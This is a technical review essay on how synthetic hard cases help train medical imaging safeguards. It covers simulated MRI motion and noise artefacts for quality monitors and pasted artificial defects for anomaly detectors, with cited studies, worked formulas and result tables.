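# Synthetic hard cases for training medical AI safeguards: which kinds help and what they miss

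## Why difficult cases are scarce and which safeguards need them

Diagnostic models are AI programs that take an X-ray, CT or MRI scan and report a disease, a finding or the outline of an organ. They make many of their mistakes on hard cases, which are scans where the condition is rare, the sign is subtle or the image is degraded. Hospitals have few labelled examples of these, so developers make artificial ones to train both diagnostic models and safeguards. Safeguards, also called monitors, are second models or checks that flag the scans on which nobody should trust the diagnostic model.

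One such scan, from the emergency department of the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, showed a broken hip in bone that was already abnormal, either from Paget's disease (which disturbs the bone's internal texture) or from a severe deformity of the ball of the joint. A model trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the same hospital missed the fracture. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested this model on 400 X-rays, and it outperformed five radiologists. When a radiologist reviewed its errors, several involved abnormal bone. The model misread half of the six hips with abnormal bone, compared with 2.5% of the whole set.

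A monitor that compared each film with ordinary hips would have had good reason to send this one to a radiologist. The Adelaide system had a check like this for metal implants, which the model could not handle. But hips with metal are plentiful (the hospital's archive held 18,981), whereas nobody had labelled the hips with abnormal bone until the audit. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) use the hip model as a worked example in *The medical algorithmic audit*. They suggest retraining on more of the cases that cause errors or, where no more exist, giving the existing ones extra weight or simulating new ones.

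### How to score a model

Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy scans that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold above which the model's score counts as positive. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. It is useful when a disease is rare, because a model that labels every scan healthy gets a balanced accuracy of 50% but an ordinary accuracy close to 100%. The same measures apply to monitors, which detect diagnostic errors by the model or unreadable scans instead of disease.

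A model can have a good AUROC at a new hospital even when its threshold no longer works there. The Adelaide team also ran an external test, using real patients from Stanford, a hospital that had supplied no training data. AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the model caught only 30 of 40 fractures, so sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0% and balanced accuracy from 97.5% to 87.5%. A lower threshold would have restored the sensitivity, but a hospital needs its own labelled fractures to find that threshold. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The chest X-ray model's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% at the training hospital to 0.8% at Stanford, or about one patient in 121, while its AUROC there stayed above 0.82.

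Outlines need a different measure. Dice compares the model's outline $A$ with an expert's outline $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where the bars count pixels. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 90 score 0.9. The measure is harsh on small things: a 10-pixel lesion with an outline of the right size that sits a little to one side and shares 5 pixels scores only 0.5.

### What makes a scan hard

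The most familiar reason difficult cases are scarce is that many diseases are rare. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which describes a public contest in chest X-ray reading, reports that a few diseases account for most of the positive scans (a long-tailed distribution) and that standard training favours them at the expense of the many rare ones.

A very common condition can have subtle signs. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull on 2,153 consecutive emergency CT scans in Geneva. The detector missed 53 bleeds, while the trainee radiologists on duty missed 12. Of the detector's misses, 19 were fresh bleeds only 2 to 5 mm thick between the brain and its outer lining, mostly along the folds where that lining is hard to tell from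 blood. Another seven were 2 to 5 mm spots of bleeding in the brain itself.

The remaining hard cases contain artefacts, which are features produced by the scanner, the patient's movement or the processing rather than by anatomy. Artefacts caused 16 of the Geneva software's 101 false alarms. They also caused 3 of the 14 false alarms in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a test of software for detecting broken necks on CT. The categories of hard cases overlap a good deal. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the children's hip fractures that a model missed were mostly subtle, and poor image quality or a cropped view made some of the fracture lines even harder to see.

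Some degradation is invisible to a human reader. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped chest X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contained, regardless of what the images showed. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups, in places nearly twice as much. Classifiers often did badly on images with very unusual profiles, though in a few datasets they did better on these than on the rest, so an unusual profile doesn't necessarily make an image hard to classify.

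### The arithmetic of rare findings

Suppose a finding appears in 1 of 2,000 scans. A hospital that collects 10,000 scans can expect about 5 examples, with about a one in eight chance of getting two or fewer. If it gets exactly 5 and the model detects them all, the measured sensitivity is 100%. But a model with true sensitivity $p$ detects all five with probability $p^5$, which stays above 2.5% until $p$ drops to about 0.48. The exact 95% interval for the sensitivity therefore runs from about 48% to 100%, so the model could still be missing half of all cases with the finding.

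Real studies often have too few difficult cases to measure error rates precisely. The 50% error rate for abnormal hips in Adelaide is based on six films, and its exact confidence interval is about 12% to 88%. In Geneva, the software caught 2 of 8 chronic subdural bleeds (old blood under the brain's lining), or 25%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 65%. Both findings are worth acting on, but the true rates remain very uncertain. A developer who trains on those few cases also has none left for testing.

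Collecting more scans of difficult cases is slow. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024), a review by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the obstacles: scans cost money, some expose patients to radiation, privacy rules restrict sharing, and experts have to annotate the images. Each of these is worse for rare diseases. *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* (Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues, 2025) notes that patients with rare diseases wait six years on average for a correct diagnosis. For much of that time, their archived scans are presumably mislabeled or unlabeled.

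### How an average hides the failures

A shortage of hard cases is difficult to notice because it usually doesn't lower the headline score much. Suppose a subtype makes up 5% of the cases of a disease, and a model detects 40% of the subtype and 98% of everything else. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the model misses 30 of the 50 with the subtype and 19 of the other 950. Overall sensitivity is still 95%, although the 5% of patients with the subtype account for about three-fifths of the misses.

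Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Hidden stratification occurs when a label such as "lung cancer" or "fracture" covers visibly different subsets that nobody has labelled separately, so the overall score hides poor performance on one of them. They cite a mild example from an earlier evaluation of the Adelaide hip model, in which sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures.

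Their chest X-ray example shows a much worse failure. A widely copied model detected pneumothorax, air that has escaped around the lung and can collapse it, with an AUROC of 0.87. But 80% of the positive scans in the test set showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 on scans with a drain but only 0.77 on scans without one, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

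The same pattern appears in commercial products and in other tasks. The Geneva software's sensitivity was 84% overall, but 95% for patients bleeding in several places and 69% for patients bleeding in one. Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward detecting and addressing corner cases* that reporting the average Dice across patients let anatomically impossible heart outlines go unnoticed.

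Radiologists can look for hidden subsets by labelling likely subtypes in advance or reviewing the errors afterwards, and software can group the scans automatically. When Oakden-Rayner's team tried automatic grouping on the pneumothorax scans, 17% of the scans in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method found almost nothing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the problem as still open, since the subsets that matter often don't match anything in the hospital's records. All of these methods need the subset to be in the test set, and at a rate of 1 in 2,000 it may not be.

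### Three kinds of monitor

If some diagnostic models will always get hard cases wrong, it makes sense to monitor them for errors. The easiest way is to use what the model already produces, but this works poorly. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on four biomedical tasks and found none that reliably prevented silent failures, which are errors the model makes with high confidence. On photographs of skin lesions, their measure of silent failure for the simplest score rose from 0.5% on familiar data to 49.3% on lesion types absent from training. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of the image that influenced the model, don't help much either. Chapagai and colleagues found that adding heatmap information to a confidence-based error detector never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011.

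That leaves monitors trained for the job, and the three main kinds each need a different sort of hard case.

An image-quality monitor rejects scans too degraded to read reliably. *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026) explains that removing bad inputs early protects every later step. To train a monitor on synthetic cases, a developer adds a simulated fault to clean scans and labels the results as degraded. The developer also controls how severe the fault is. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) raised the severity of five simulated faults from 0 to 100% and tracked its MRI model's predicted probability of an artefact, which nobody could do with scans blurred by accident.

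An anomaly detector flags scans unlike those the diagnostic model was trained on, including scans that show unfamiliar disease, such as the hip with Paget's disease. Many detectors learn only from normal scans and measure how far a new scan departs from them. According to Halimi and colleagues, detectors that rely on distance catch stark outliers but struggle with small changes in how the image was taken. Developers can also create artificial cases by painting something foreign into healthy scans, then train the detector to find it.

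A segmentation checker estimates how wrong another model's outline is when no expert outline exists, typically by predicting its Dice score. Most outlines in the available data are good. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), the median Dice score on familiar data was usually around 0.9. Scores fell on average when the data changed, but some unfamiliar scans still got good outlines and some familiar ones got bad ones, so detecting unusual scans isn't enough to find bad outlines. However, a developer can easily make bad outlines by damaging correct ones, and can compute the exact Dice score of each result.

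The scarcity affects monitors too. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a more general monitor for an FDA-cleared brain-bleed detector, using a panel of five models that read the same scan and vote. The detector was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. On 138 of those, nearly a quarter, all five models agreed with the wrong answer. These were mostly extremely subtle bleeds or harmless features that closely resemble blood. The gain from more training data began to level off at around 10,000 scans, which suggests that more ordinary scans would not have fixed this. The panel's training data probably had too few cases like the ones it got wrong.

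### Five ways to make an artificial case

Developers have five main methods:

- Simulated artefacts: software adds to a clean scan the blur, ghosting or noise that a moving patient or a faulty scanner would have produced.
- Painted abnormalities: a program alters a patch of a healthy scan, for example by blending in tissue from elsewhere, so that a detector can learn to spot what doesn't belong.
- Corrupted outlines: a program shifts, shrinks or cuts holes in a correct outline and records how wrong the result is.
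- Inserted lesions: a developer places a real or modelled lesion in a healthy patient's scan, at a chosen size and faintness.
- Fully generated images: a network trained on real scans produces entirely new ones, often to order for a given disease or group of patients.

Full generation relies mostly on two kinds of network. One is the generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images from a mix of real and generated ones as real or fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to catch fakes and the generator to produce fakes that the discriminator misses, until the fakes resemble real images. The pair can also end up producing only a narrow range of similar images, a fault engineers call mode collapse.

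A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real scans in small steps until nothing else remains, and the network learns to undo the steps. To make a new scan, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges. A label or written description can steer either kind of network towards a particular disease.

Augmentation means adding altered or synthetic images to a training set. Finetti and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of augmentation in rare diseases and concluded that it made models more robust. That conclusion deserves little weight because they excluded reports of failed attempts.

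Full generation is also circular, because the network learns what a disease looks like from real scans and can learn very little from five examples. Physics-based simulation avoids this by combining digital models of the body and the scanner, but somebody has to know the disease well enough to describe it to a computer.

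## Simulated scan artefacts for image-quality monitors

Movement during MRI scans is very common, and engineers understand it well enough to simulate its effects from first principles. A structural brain scan takes about five minutes, and *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* (Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix, 2026) cites a survey in which staff had to repeat part of the scan in 19.8% of MRI examinations because of movement. According to *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*, movement affects MRI more than CT or ultrasound because MRI takes longer. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want a monitor that rejects spoiled scans, and developers can train one by adding simulated movement to as many clean scans as they need. It is much less clear that a monitor trained this way will recognise real movement.

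### How movement spoils the picture

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies rather than pixels. Each spatial frequency is a pattern of light and dark stripes with a given spacing and direction, and the scanner measures how strong the stripes are and where they fall. The grid of these measurements is called k-space. Its centre holds the measurements for broad stripes, which set the overall brightness and contrast, and its edges hold those for fine stripes, which make boundaries sharp. A computer then adds up all the stripes (an inverse Fourier transform) to make the picture, so every value in k-space affects every pixel.

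The scanner fills k-space one line at a time. Each line takes so little time that the head is practically still, but the whole grid takes minutes. If the patient moves partway through, the scanner records some lines with the head in one position and some with it in another, and the computer adds them up as if the head had stayed still.

Shifting the head leaves the strength of each stripe pattern alone and changes only where the stripes fall. For a strip of $N$ pixels, a shift of $d$ pixels multiplies the value at frequency $k$ by a phase factor, a complex number of size 1:

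$$e^{-2\pi i k d/N}$$

Suppose a strip of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, is black except for a dot of brightness 1 at pixel 0. All eight k-space values are then 1. The scanner records the even-numbered values, the patient moves by two pixels, and the scanner records the odd-numbered values. The phase factor turns values 1, 3, 5 and 7 into $-i$, $i$, $-i$ and $i$. After the inverse transform, the picture has four dots of brightness 0.5, at pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6. The dots at 0 and 2 mark the old and new positions. The dots at 4 and 6 are ghosts, at positions the original dot never occupied.

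Now suppose the scanner sweeps k-space from one edge to the other, and the patient makes the same movement halfway through. The dot blurs, with brightness 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 at pixels 0, 1 and 2 and fainter traces on either side. The same movement can therefore cause ghosts or blur, depending on the order in which the scanner records the lines.

Real scans behave similarly. Safari, Eidex and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction*, explain that regular movement, such as breathing, produces separate ghosts, while irregular movement spreads a diffuse haze. The artefact also depends on which part of k-space is being recorded when the patient moves. According to *Simultaneous Image Quality Improvement and Artefacts Correction in Accelerated MRI* (2025), movement during the central lines often causes ghosting, and movement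 during the outer lines often causes blur and ringing (ripples beside sharp edges).

### Simulating the movement

The usual program starts from a finished, clean scan:

1. It samples several head positions, each a random rotation and shift within set limits.
2. It moves the clean image into each position and takes the Fourier transform, which gives a complete k-space for each position.
3. It builds a single k-space from parts of these, as if the patient had moved between one part of the recording and the next.
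4. It inverts the result to get a spoiled picture.

Safari and colleagues describe a shortcut for simulating shifts alone. The program picks random lines of the original k-space and multiplies each by a phase factor, often leaving the centre unchanged. Rotations need the longer method because turning the head also turns its k-space.

The k-space in step 2 is computed from the finished MRI image, which normally keeps only the size of each complex pixel value and not its phase. *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* calls this a "pseudo" k-space. Researchers use it because large collections such as the UK Biobank typically don't offer the raw recordings. The same paper calls for large-scale comparisons between these simulated artefacts and those caused by real patients' movement.

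Heart scans need a different kind of simulation because the heart moves even when the patient lies still. *Automatic CNN-based detection of cardiac MR motion artefacts using k-space data augmentation* corrupted heart scans to imitate breathing and mistimed heartbeat triggering. It used several levels of severity so that the network could train on progressively harder examples. One way to imitate mistiming is to swap k-space lines between different moments of the heartbeat. *Physics-Aware Motion Simulation for T2\*-Weighted Brain MRI* (2023) argues that swapping lines doesn't reproduce the full range of movement artefacts.

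### Noise, contrast and how bad to make them

Noise in MRI comes mostly from the electronics and enters k-space as random complex numbers. *Simultaneous Image Quality Improvement and Artefacts Correction in Accelerated MRI* simulates this directly, adding at most enough noise to halve the signal-to-noise ratio. In the finished image, the noise no longer follows a bell curve because brightness can't go below zero. Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, more simply add bell-curve noise to the image, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that sets the severity.

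They simulate poor contrast by raising every pixel's intensity $I$ to a power:

$$I_c = I^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{\beta}$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the power less than 1, which brings the intensities of bright and dark tissue closer together. (The paper prints the exponent as $1/e^{\beta}$, but with its negative values of $\beta$ that would increase the contrast, whereas the measured contrast fell.) The contrast that matters on these scans is between the brain's white and grey matter, which the team measured as the difference between their mean intensities divided by the sum. If white matter is 1.38 times as bright as grey, the measure is 0.16. With $\beta = -0.375$, the power is about 0.69, so the ratio falls to 1.25 and the measure to 0.11.

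To choose $\beta$ and $\sigma$, the team matched the synthetic scans to clinical ones that human raters had graded as good, moderately degraded or severely degraded for each fault. They measured up to 50 clinical scans per grade, tried several ranges of each setting, and kept the ranges whose averages came closest to the clinical ones. Contrast averaged 0.131 in clinical scans with moderately poor contrast and 0.124 in the synthetic equivalents, compared with 0.101 and 0.097 for severely poor contrast. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 44 in moderately noisy clinical scans and 38 in the synthetic ones. For severe noise, both averages were in the mid-twenties.

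This is careful work, but it probably makes the severe faults too mild. Both measurements need software that outlines white and grey matter, and the software failed on 12 of the 50 scans with severely poor contrast and 7 of the 16 with severe noise. The team had to leave those out, so the target for severe noise is based on the nine scans the software could outline.

The team could not match the severity of simulated movement to the raters' grades. They tried two published sharpness measures that need no clean reference image, but neither correlated significantly with the grades, because both also respond to contrast. They therefore reused settings from their earlier work. The simulated patient takes four positions, with rotations of 2 to 4 degrees and shifts of 2 to 4 mm for moderate movement, and rotations of 5 to 8 degrees and shifts of 5 to 8 mm for severe movement.

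### The Paris hospital study

Loizillon and colleagues built their monitor for the public hospitals of Greater Paris, whose data warehouse holds more than 200,000 brain scans of the type it checks, from 39 hospitals. In an earlier survey, the same group had found that a quarter of the scans in a large sample were unusable. The team could not use existing tools such as MRIQC because these first outline the brain's tissues, a step that often fails on the scans a monitor should reject.

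The team collected 1,222 clean scans from three research datasets, set 61 aside for testing and corrupted all of them with each fault. They trained two networks for each of movement, noise and poor contrast, one to detect moderate degradation and one to detect severe degradation. Then they fine-tuned each network on 3,660 clinical scans with human grades, retraining only its last three layers, and tested it on 385 more. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the clinical scans alone. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

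| Fault | Synthetic test | Real test, clinical training only | Real test, synthetic training then fine-tuning | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate movement | 99.5 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 73.2 |
| Severe movement | 100 | 73.8 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| Moderate noise | 87.4 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| Severe noise | 97.8 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 91.0 |
| Moderately poor contrast | 90.2 | 67.9 | 74.1 | 84.9 |
| Severely poor contrast | 97.6 | 84.9 | 90.6 | 87.9 |

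(With so few severely noisy clinical scans, the real test for severe noise was to detect any noise at all.)

Synthetic training helped with every fault. The biggest gain was 8.7 points, for severe movement. Only 57 test scans had severe movement, so this gain is equivalent to catching ten more of them with no extra false alarms. For moderate movement the gain was 6 points, but the monitor still scored only 64.4%, which is closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

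The two tests differ in more than realism, so the drop from 99.5% to 64.4% can't be read simply as a synthetic-to-real gap, meaning the difference between a model's scores on synthetic and on real test images. The synthetic labels were exact, whereas the real ones came from people who often disagreed about moderate movement, and even the raters averaged only 73.2% against the agreed label. The synthetic scans had either no added movement or at least 2 degrees and 2 mm of it, while real patients move by any amount. Most of the brains in the synthetic test had probably appeared in training too, because 1,143 of the 1,222 research scans came from just 70 people and the team chose the test scans at random. The networks were also fine-tuned between the two tests. The paper gives no score on clinical scans for the networks trained only on synthetic data, which would isolate the gap.

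The monitor combined its networks' outputs into one verdict and identified bad scans with 87.1% balanced accuracy, 3.5 points better than the group's previous system. The two systems also differed in design, since the previous one used a single network to grade overall quality directly. When the team trained the new networks on clinical scans alone, the monitor scored 84.8%, so synthetic training accounts for 2.2 points of the gain. The raters scored 91.6%. The 385 test scans came from the same hospitals as the 3,660 used for fine-tuning, so this was not an external test.

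Synthetic scans might help more when a developer has far fewer labelled ones. *Improving Quality Control of MRI Images Using Synthetic Motion Data* (2025) tested this with only 115 real training scans, seven of them of poor or fair quality. A network trained on these alone never correctly identified a poor or fair scan. A network first trained on synthetic movement identified a few, and its balanced accuracy over three grades was 41%, up from 35%, where guessing scores 33%. The test set contained only nine poor or fair scans, so the result shows only that synthetic training got the network to use the rarest grade at all.

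### Training on synthetic movement alone

Bricout and colleagues dispensed with real examples of movement altogether. In the 2025 preprint of their study, *Estimating Head Motion in Structural MRI Using a Deep Neural Network*, they describe taking 449 clean scans of children and young adults from New York and making 300 spoiled versions of each. They trained a network to estimate the amount of movement as a distance instead of a grade. For a movement that combines a rotation and a shift, the distance is

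$$E = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}R^2\,\mathrm{Trace}(A^{\top}A) + \lVert t + A x_c \rVert^2}$$

where $A$ is the rotation matrix minus the identity, $t$ is the shift, $x_c$ is the centre of the scan and $R$ is the radius of the head, which they set at 82.5 mm. The formula gives a typical displacement across the whole head. A 2 mm shift without rotation scores 2 mm, and a 2-degree turn about the centre scores about 1.8 mm.

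The test on real scans used the MR-ART dataset, in which 148 adults each had three scans, one lying still, one nodding five times and one nodding ten times. Two neuroradiologists rated each scan as good, medium or bad without knowing which of the three it was. The team compared the network's estimates with these ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the scans in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. For synthetic scans, the team used $R^2$, the share of the variation in true movement that the estimates explain.

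They tested four versions. Two of them also trained on random changes that had nothing to do with movement:

| Network | Random changes during training | $R^2$ on synthetic scans | Rank correlation with real ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 0.917 | -0.10 |
| Larger | None | 0.940 | 0.11 |
| Larger | Noise or blur | 0.921 | 0.66 |
| Larger | Noise or blur, and contrast | 0.898 | 0.71 |

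The version with the worst synthetic score did best on real scans. A developer who had only synthetic test images would have picked the version that scored 0.940, which was nearly useless on real patients. (The preprint's main text gives both 0.94 and 0.71 as results for "our model", but no single version achieved both.)

The basic network and the best one differ in architecture as well as training, so the fair comparison is among the three larger networks. Most of the improvement came from adding noise and blur, which raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.66. With about 440 scans, that increase is too large to be due to chance. Adding varied contrast raised the correlation to 0.71, a gain small enough that it might not recur in another training run. The team didn't test varied contrast on its own.

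Bricout and colleagues suggest that noise and blur matter so much to a network that estimates movement because they make the training scans more realistic and imitate different scanner settings. I would put more weight on shortcuts as an explanation.

When the training scans all come from similar scanners and are clean apart from the simulated movement, any loss of sharpness or odd texture, including faint traces of the simulation software, is a reliable sign of movement. On a real scan, the same signs may come from an older scanner or a different protocol. Adding random noise and blur to the training scans makes these signs less reliable, because a scan can then look grainy or soft without any movement, and the network has to find something more specific, such as ghosts. This also explains the lower synthetic score, since the synthetic test scans had no added noise or blur and the shortcuts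 still worked on them.

The result also casts doubt on two earlier monitors that Bricout and colleagues describe. Both graded synthetic movement with about 90% accuracy, but neither had been tested on real movement. Bricout and colleagues' own basic network would have looked just as good if it had been tested only on synthetic movement.

For a wider check, the team ran the final version on 15 real datasets, one from a university imaging centre they had held out and 14 from elsewhere. Most had no movement ratings, so the team compared the network's estimates with the thickness of the brain's cortex, which is known to look thinner to measuring software when a person moves. After allowing for age and sex, higher estimated movement went with a thinner cortex in 12 of the 15 datasets, including one from a different manufacturer's scanners. The estimates also varied with age in the expected way.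 This is decent but indirect evidence that the network responds to something real across scanners. Blur from other causes might also make the cortex look thinner, and a hospital can't use a correlation across a group to decide which scans to reject.

MR-ART also makes it possible to train on real, though staged, movement. Bakhale and Sao (2026), in *Attention-Gated Convolutional Networks for Scanner-Agnostic Quality Assessment*, did this and tested their network on 200 people from 17 other sites. Nithianandam, Kaur and Sao (2026), in *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI*, built a simpler detector without a deep network. It used statistics of how sharply brightness changes across the scan, and reached up to 94% accuracy on familiar sites and 89% on new ones. Those figures aren't comparable with a rank correlation, but any monitor trained on synthetic movement should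 beat a detector this simple.

### Does more exact physics help?

The standard simulation is crude because it makes the head jump unrealistically between four positions and ignores how movement disturbs the scanner's magnetic field. *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* (2025) warns that even a more elaborate simulation, modelled on real nods and turns, may oversimplify how people move. A natural response is to simulate the physics more accurately.

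The most direct evidence suggests that more complex simulation does little to improve a monitor. In a companion study of movement alone, *Automatic motion artefact detection in brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images*, Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024) tried such simulations, including ones that work in k-space, and found no significant improvement in detection. But they then trained their networks on thousands of real scans, which could have made up for simpler simulations. A network that never trains on real movement might benefit more.

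*MoSAIK* (Dabrowski, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) goes much further with the physics, but its purpose is to correct movement rather than flag it. It deals with a common type of brain scan in which the scanner records lines in batches, each spread across k-space like the teeth of a comb. A single nod therefore spoils a set of spaced lines rather than a solid block. The team read the actual timing from the scanner's files and used it to make a million spoiled examples, each with between 1 and 32 movements, from 53 clean acquisitions. On real scans of four volunteers, the correction improved a measure of focus in more than three-quarters of the slices, but it was less reliable when the volunteers moved freely.

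Exact timing is useful for correction because the network has to estimate where the head was when the scanner recorded each line, while a monitor only has to detect that something went wrong. *MoSAIK* doesn't compare its simulation with a cruder one, so it doesn't show how much exact timing helps, even with correction.

*Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction* (Safari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that simulated movement leaves something out. It compares a new correction method with a network trained only on simulated pairs of clean and spoiled scans. After the new method had adapted to real spoiled scans, without clean versions to copy, it did better than that network on MR-ART by up to 2 decibels, or about 37% less squared error. It came within half a decibel of a network trained on real pairs. Some of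 the advantage may come from the method's different design, but real scans seem to have supplied information that the simulation lacked.

Realistic anatomy may matter less than either. Dabrowski and colleagues also trained a version of their network only on scans of fruit, vegetables, a raw chicken and containers of water, and it still reduced the artefacts in a human brain scan. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) trains networks on everyday images instead of anatomy to turn incomplete MRI recordings into pictures. Its simulation matches how the scanner samples k-space and covers a wide range of noise levels. That fits with what Bricout and colleagues found. For a developer with limited time, varying the noise and contrast looks like a better use of it than modelling the movement more exactly. That could change if somebody trains the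 same monitor on crude and exact movement and tests both versions on real scans without fine-tuning.

### When several faults occur together

Simulations often add one fault at a time, although a real scan can be noisy, blurred and poorly lit at once. Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *An Unsupervised Approach for Artifact Severity Scoring in Multi-Contrast MR Images*, trained a monitor with single faults, using 297 good scans from a multiple sclerosis trial. Software added noise, ghosting, uneven brightness or coarse resolution to a clean image. Training pushed the spoiled copy's score above the clean image's score, by a margin between 0 and 1 that grew with the severity of the fault.

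Scores on clinical scans reached 6. The team suspects that overlapping faults may be the reason and plans to simulate combinations. They suggest flagging any scan that scores above 1, but this would have flagged 83% of the 124 clinical scans they tried, and a hospital could hardly use a monitor that rejects so many. Most of the scans did have thick slices, and therefore coarse resolution, so the monitor was responding to a real feature. But the scans came from the same trial as the training data, and the team had no human ratings to show how many a radiologist would have rejected.

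CT has the same problem. Low-dose CT scans often combine noise, streaks from metal, scattered X-rays and artefacts from taking too few views, but most research on automatic quality scoring deals with one of these at a time, according to *TFKT V2*. There is now a public set of low-dose CT scans with mixed faults and radiologists' quality scores, so developers can at least measure how well a monitor trained on single faults performs on mixed ones.

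## Artificial abnormalities for anomaly detectors

Detecting anomalies is harder than monitoring image quality, because engineers can list the main scanner faults in advance but nobody can collect examples of every disease. A detector trained on ten diseases may miss an eleventh. Developers therefore often train it on healthy scans with artificial defects added. These defects don't have to resemble any particular disease, unlike the realistic lesions that developers insert to train a detector for one condition. Developers hope that a network that can find many kinds of defect will also detect a tumour or a stroke.

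### Blending in a foreign patch

The most common defect is a piece of another healthy scan. Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023), in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, describe how a program cuts a patch from one scan and blends it into a random place in another:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_{fp}$$

Here $x$ is the original brightness of a pixel, $x_{fp}$ is the brightness of the foreign patch at that point, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the patch, which the program picks at random between 0.3 and 1. If the original pixel is 100, the patch is 160 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new pixel is 130. The network receives only the altered scan and has to estimate $\alpha$ at every pixel, with 0 for untouched tissue. On a patient's scan, that estimate is the anomaly score.

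The patch is real tissue, so its texture is natural and only its location is wrong. But if brightness jumps from 100 to 130 along a straight edge of the patch, the network can learn to detect that edge, and few diseases have edges like that. To prevent this, Naval Marimont and Tarroni blurred the edge of the patch so that $\alpha$ rises gradually from 0, and replaced the usual boxes with a mixture of boxes, spheres and irregular blobs. To make a blob, the program moves a spherical brush of changing size at random through a block of pixels and keeps the pixels the brush touches.

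They tested the changes on abdominal CT scans with other kinds of artificial defects, such as patches of noise and local distortions. They measured average precision, which summarises precision (the share of flagged pixels that are abnormal) over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, while random scoring gives a score equal to the share of all pixels that are abnormal, which is often below 0.05.

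A network trained on hard-edged boxes scored 0.845. When the team added noise defects with soft edges to the test, its score fell to 0.740, which suggests that it had indeed relied on edges. Training on varied shapes instead of boxes raised this to 0.817. Training on soft edges at first lowered the score, from 0.740 to 0.681 with boxes and from 0.817 to 0.721 with varied shapes. It helped only after the team doubled the width of the patches, when the soft-edged version scored 0.894 and the hard-edged one 0.874. Combining both kinds of network gave 0.940. The team didn't report a combination of hard-edged networks alone, so some of that gain may come simply from averaging several networks.

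### Holding out some kinds of defect

All of those scores come from artificial defects, and a high score on them can be as misleading here as it was with head movement. A network can keep improving at finding pasted patches while getting worse at finding disease, so without diseased scans to check against, the developer can't tell when to stop training.

Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Many tasks make light work*, proposed holding out some kinds of defect. A network trains on one kind, and the developer monitors its score on kinds it has never met, as a stand-in for unknown disease. This only works if the kinds look different from each other, so the team designed five:

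- a patch from another scan in the same collection
- a patch from unrelated images (abdominal scans for brains, everyday photographs for chest X-rays)
- a distortion that pulls tissue towards a point
- a distortion that pushes tissue away from a point
- a gradual brightening or darkening of an area

For the patches they used Poisson blending, which copies the differences between neighbouring pixels and lets the surrounding scan set the overall brightness. If $v$ stands for those differences in the patch, the program looks for the brightness $f$ inside the pasted region $h$ that solves

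$$\min_f \int_h |\nabla f - v|^2 \quad \text{with } f = x \text{ on the border of } h$$

In one dimension, a patch with brightness 20, 50, 20, pasted where the scan has brightness 100, becomes 100, 130, 100, which keeps the bump but removes the visible seam.

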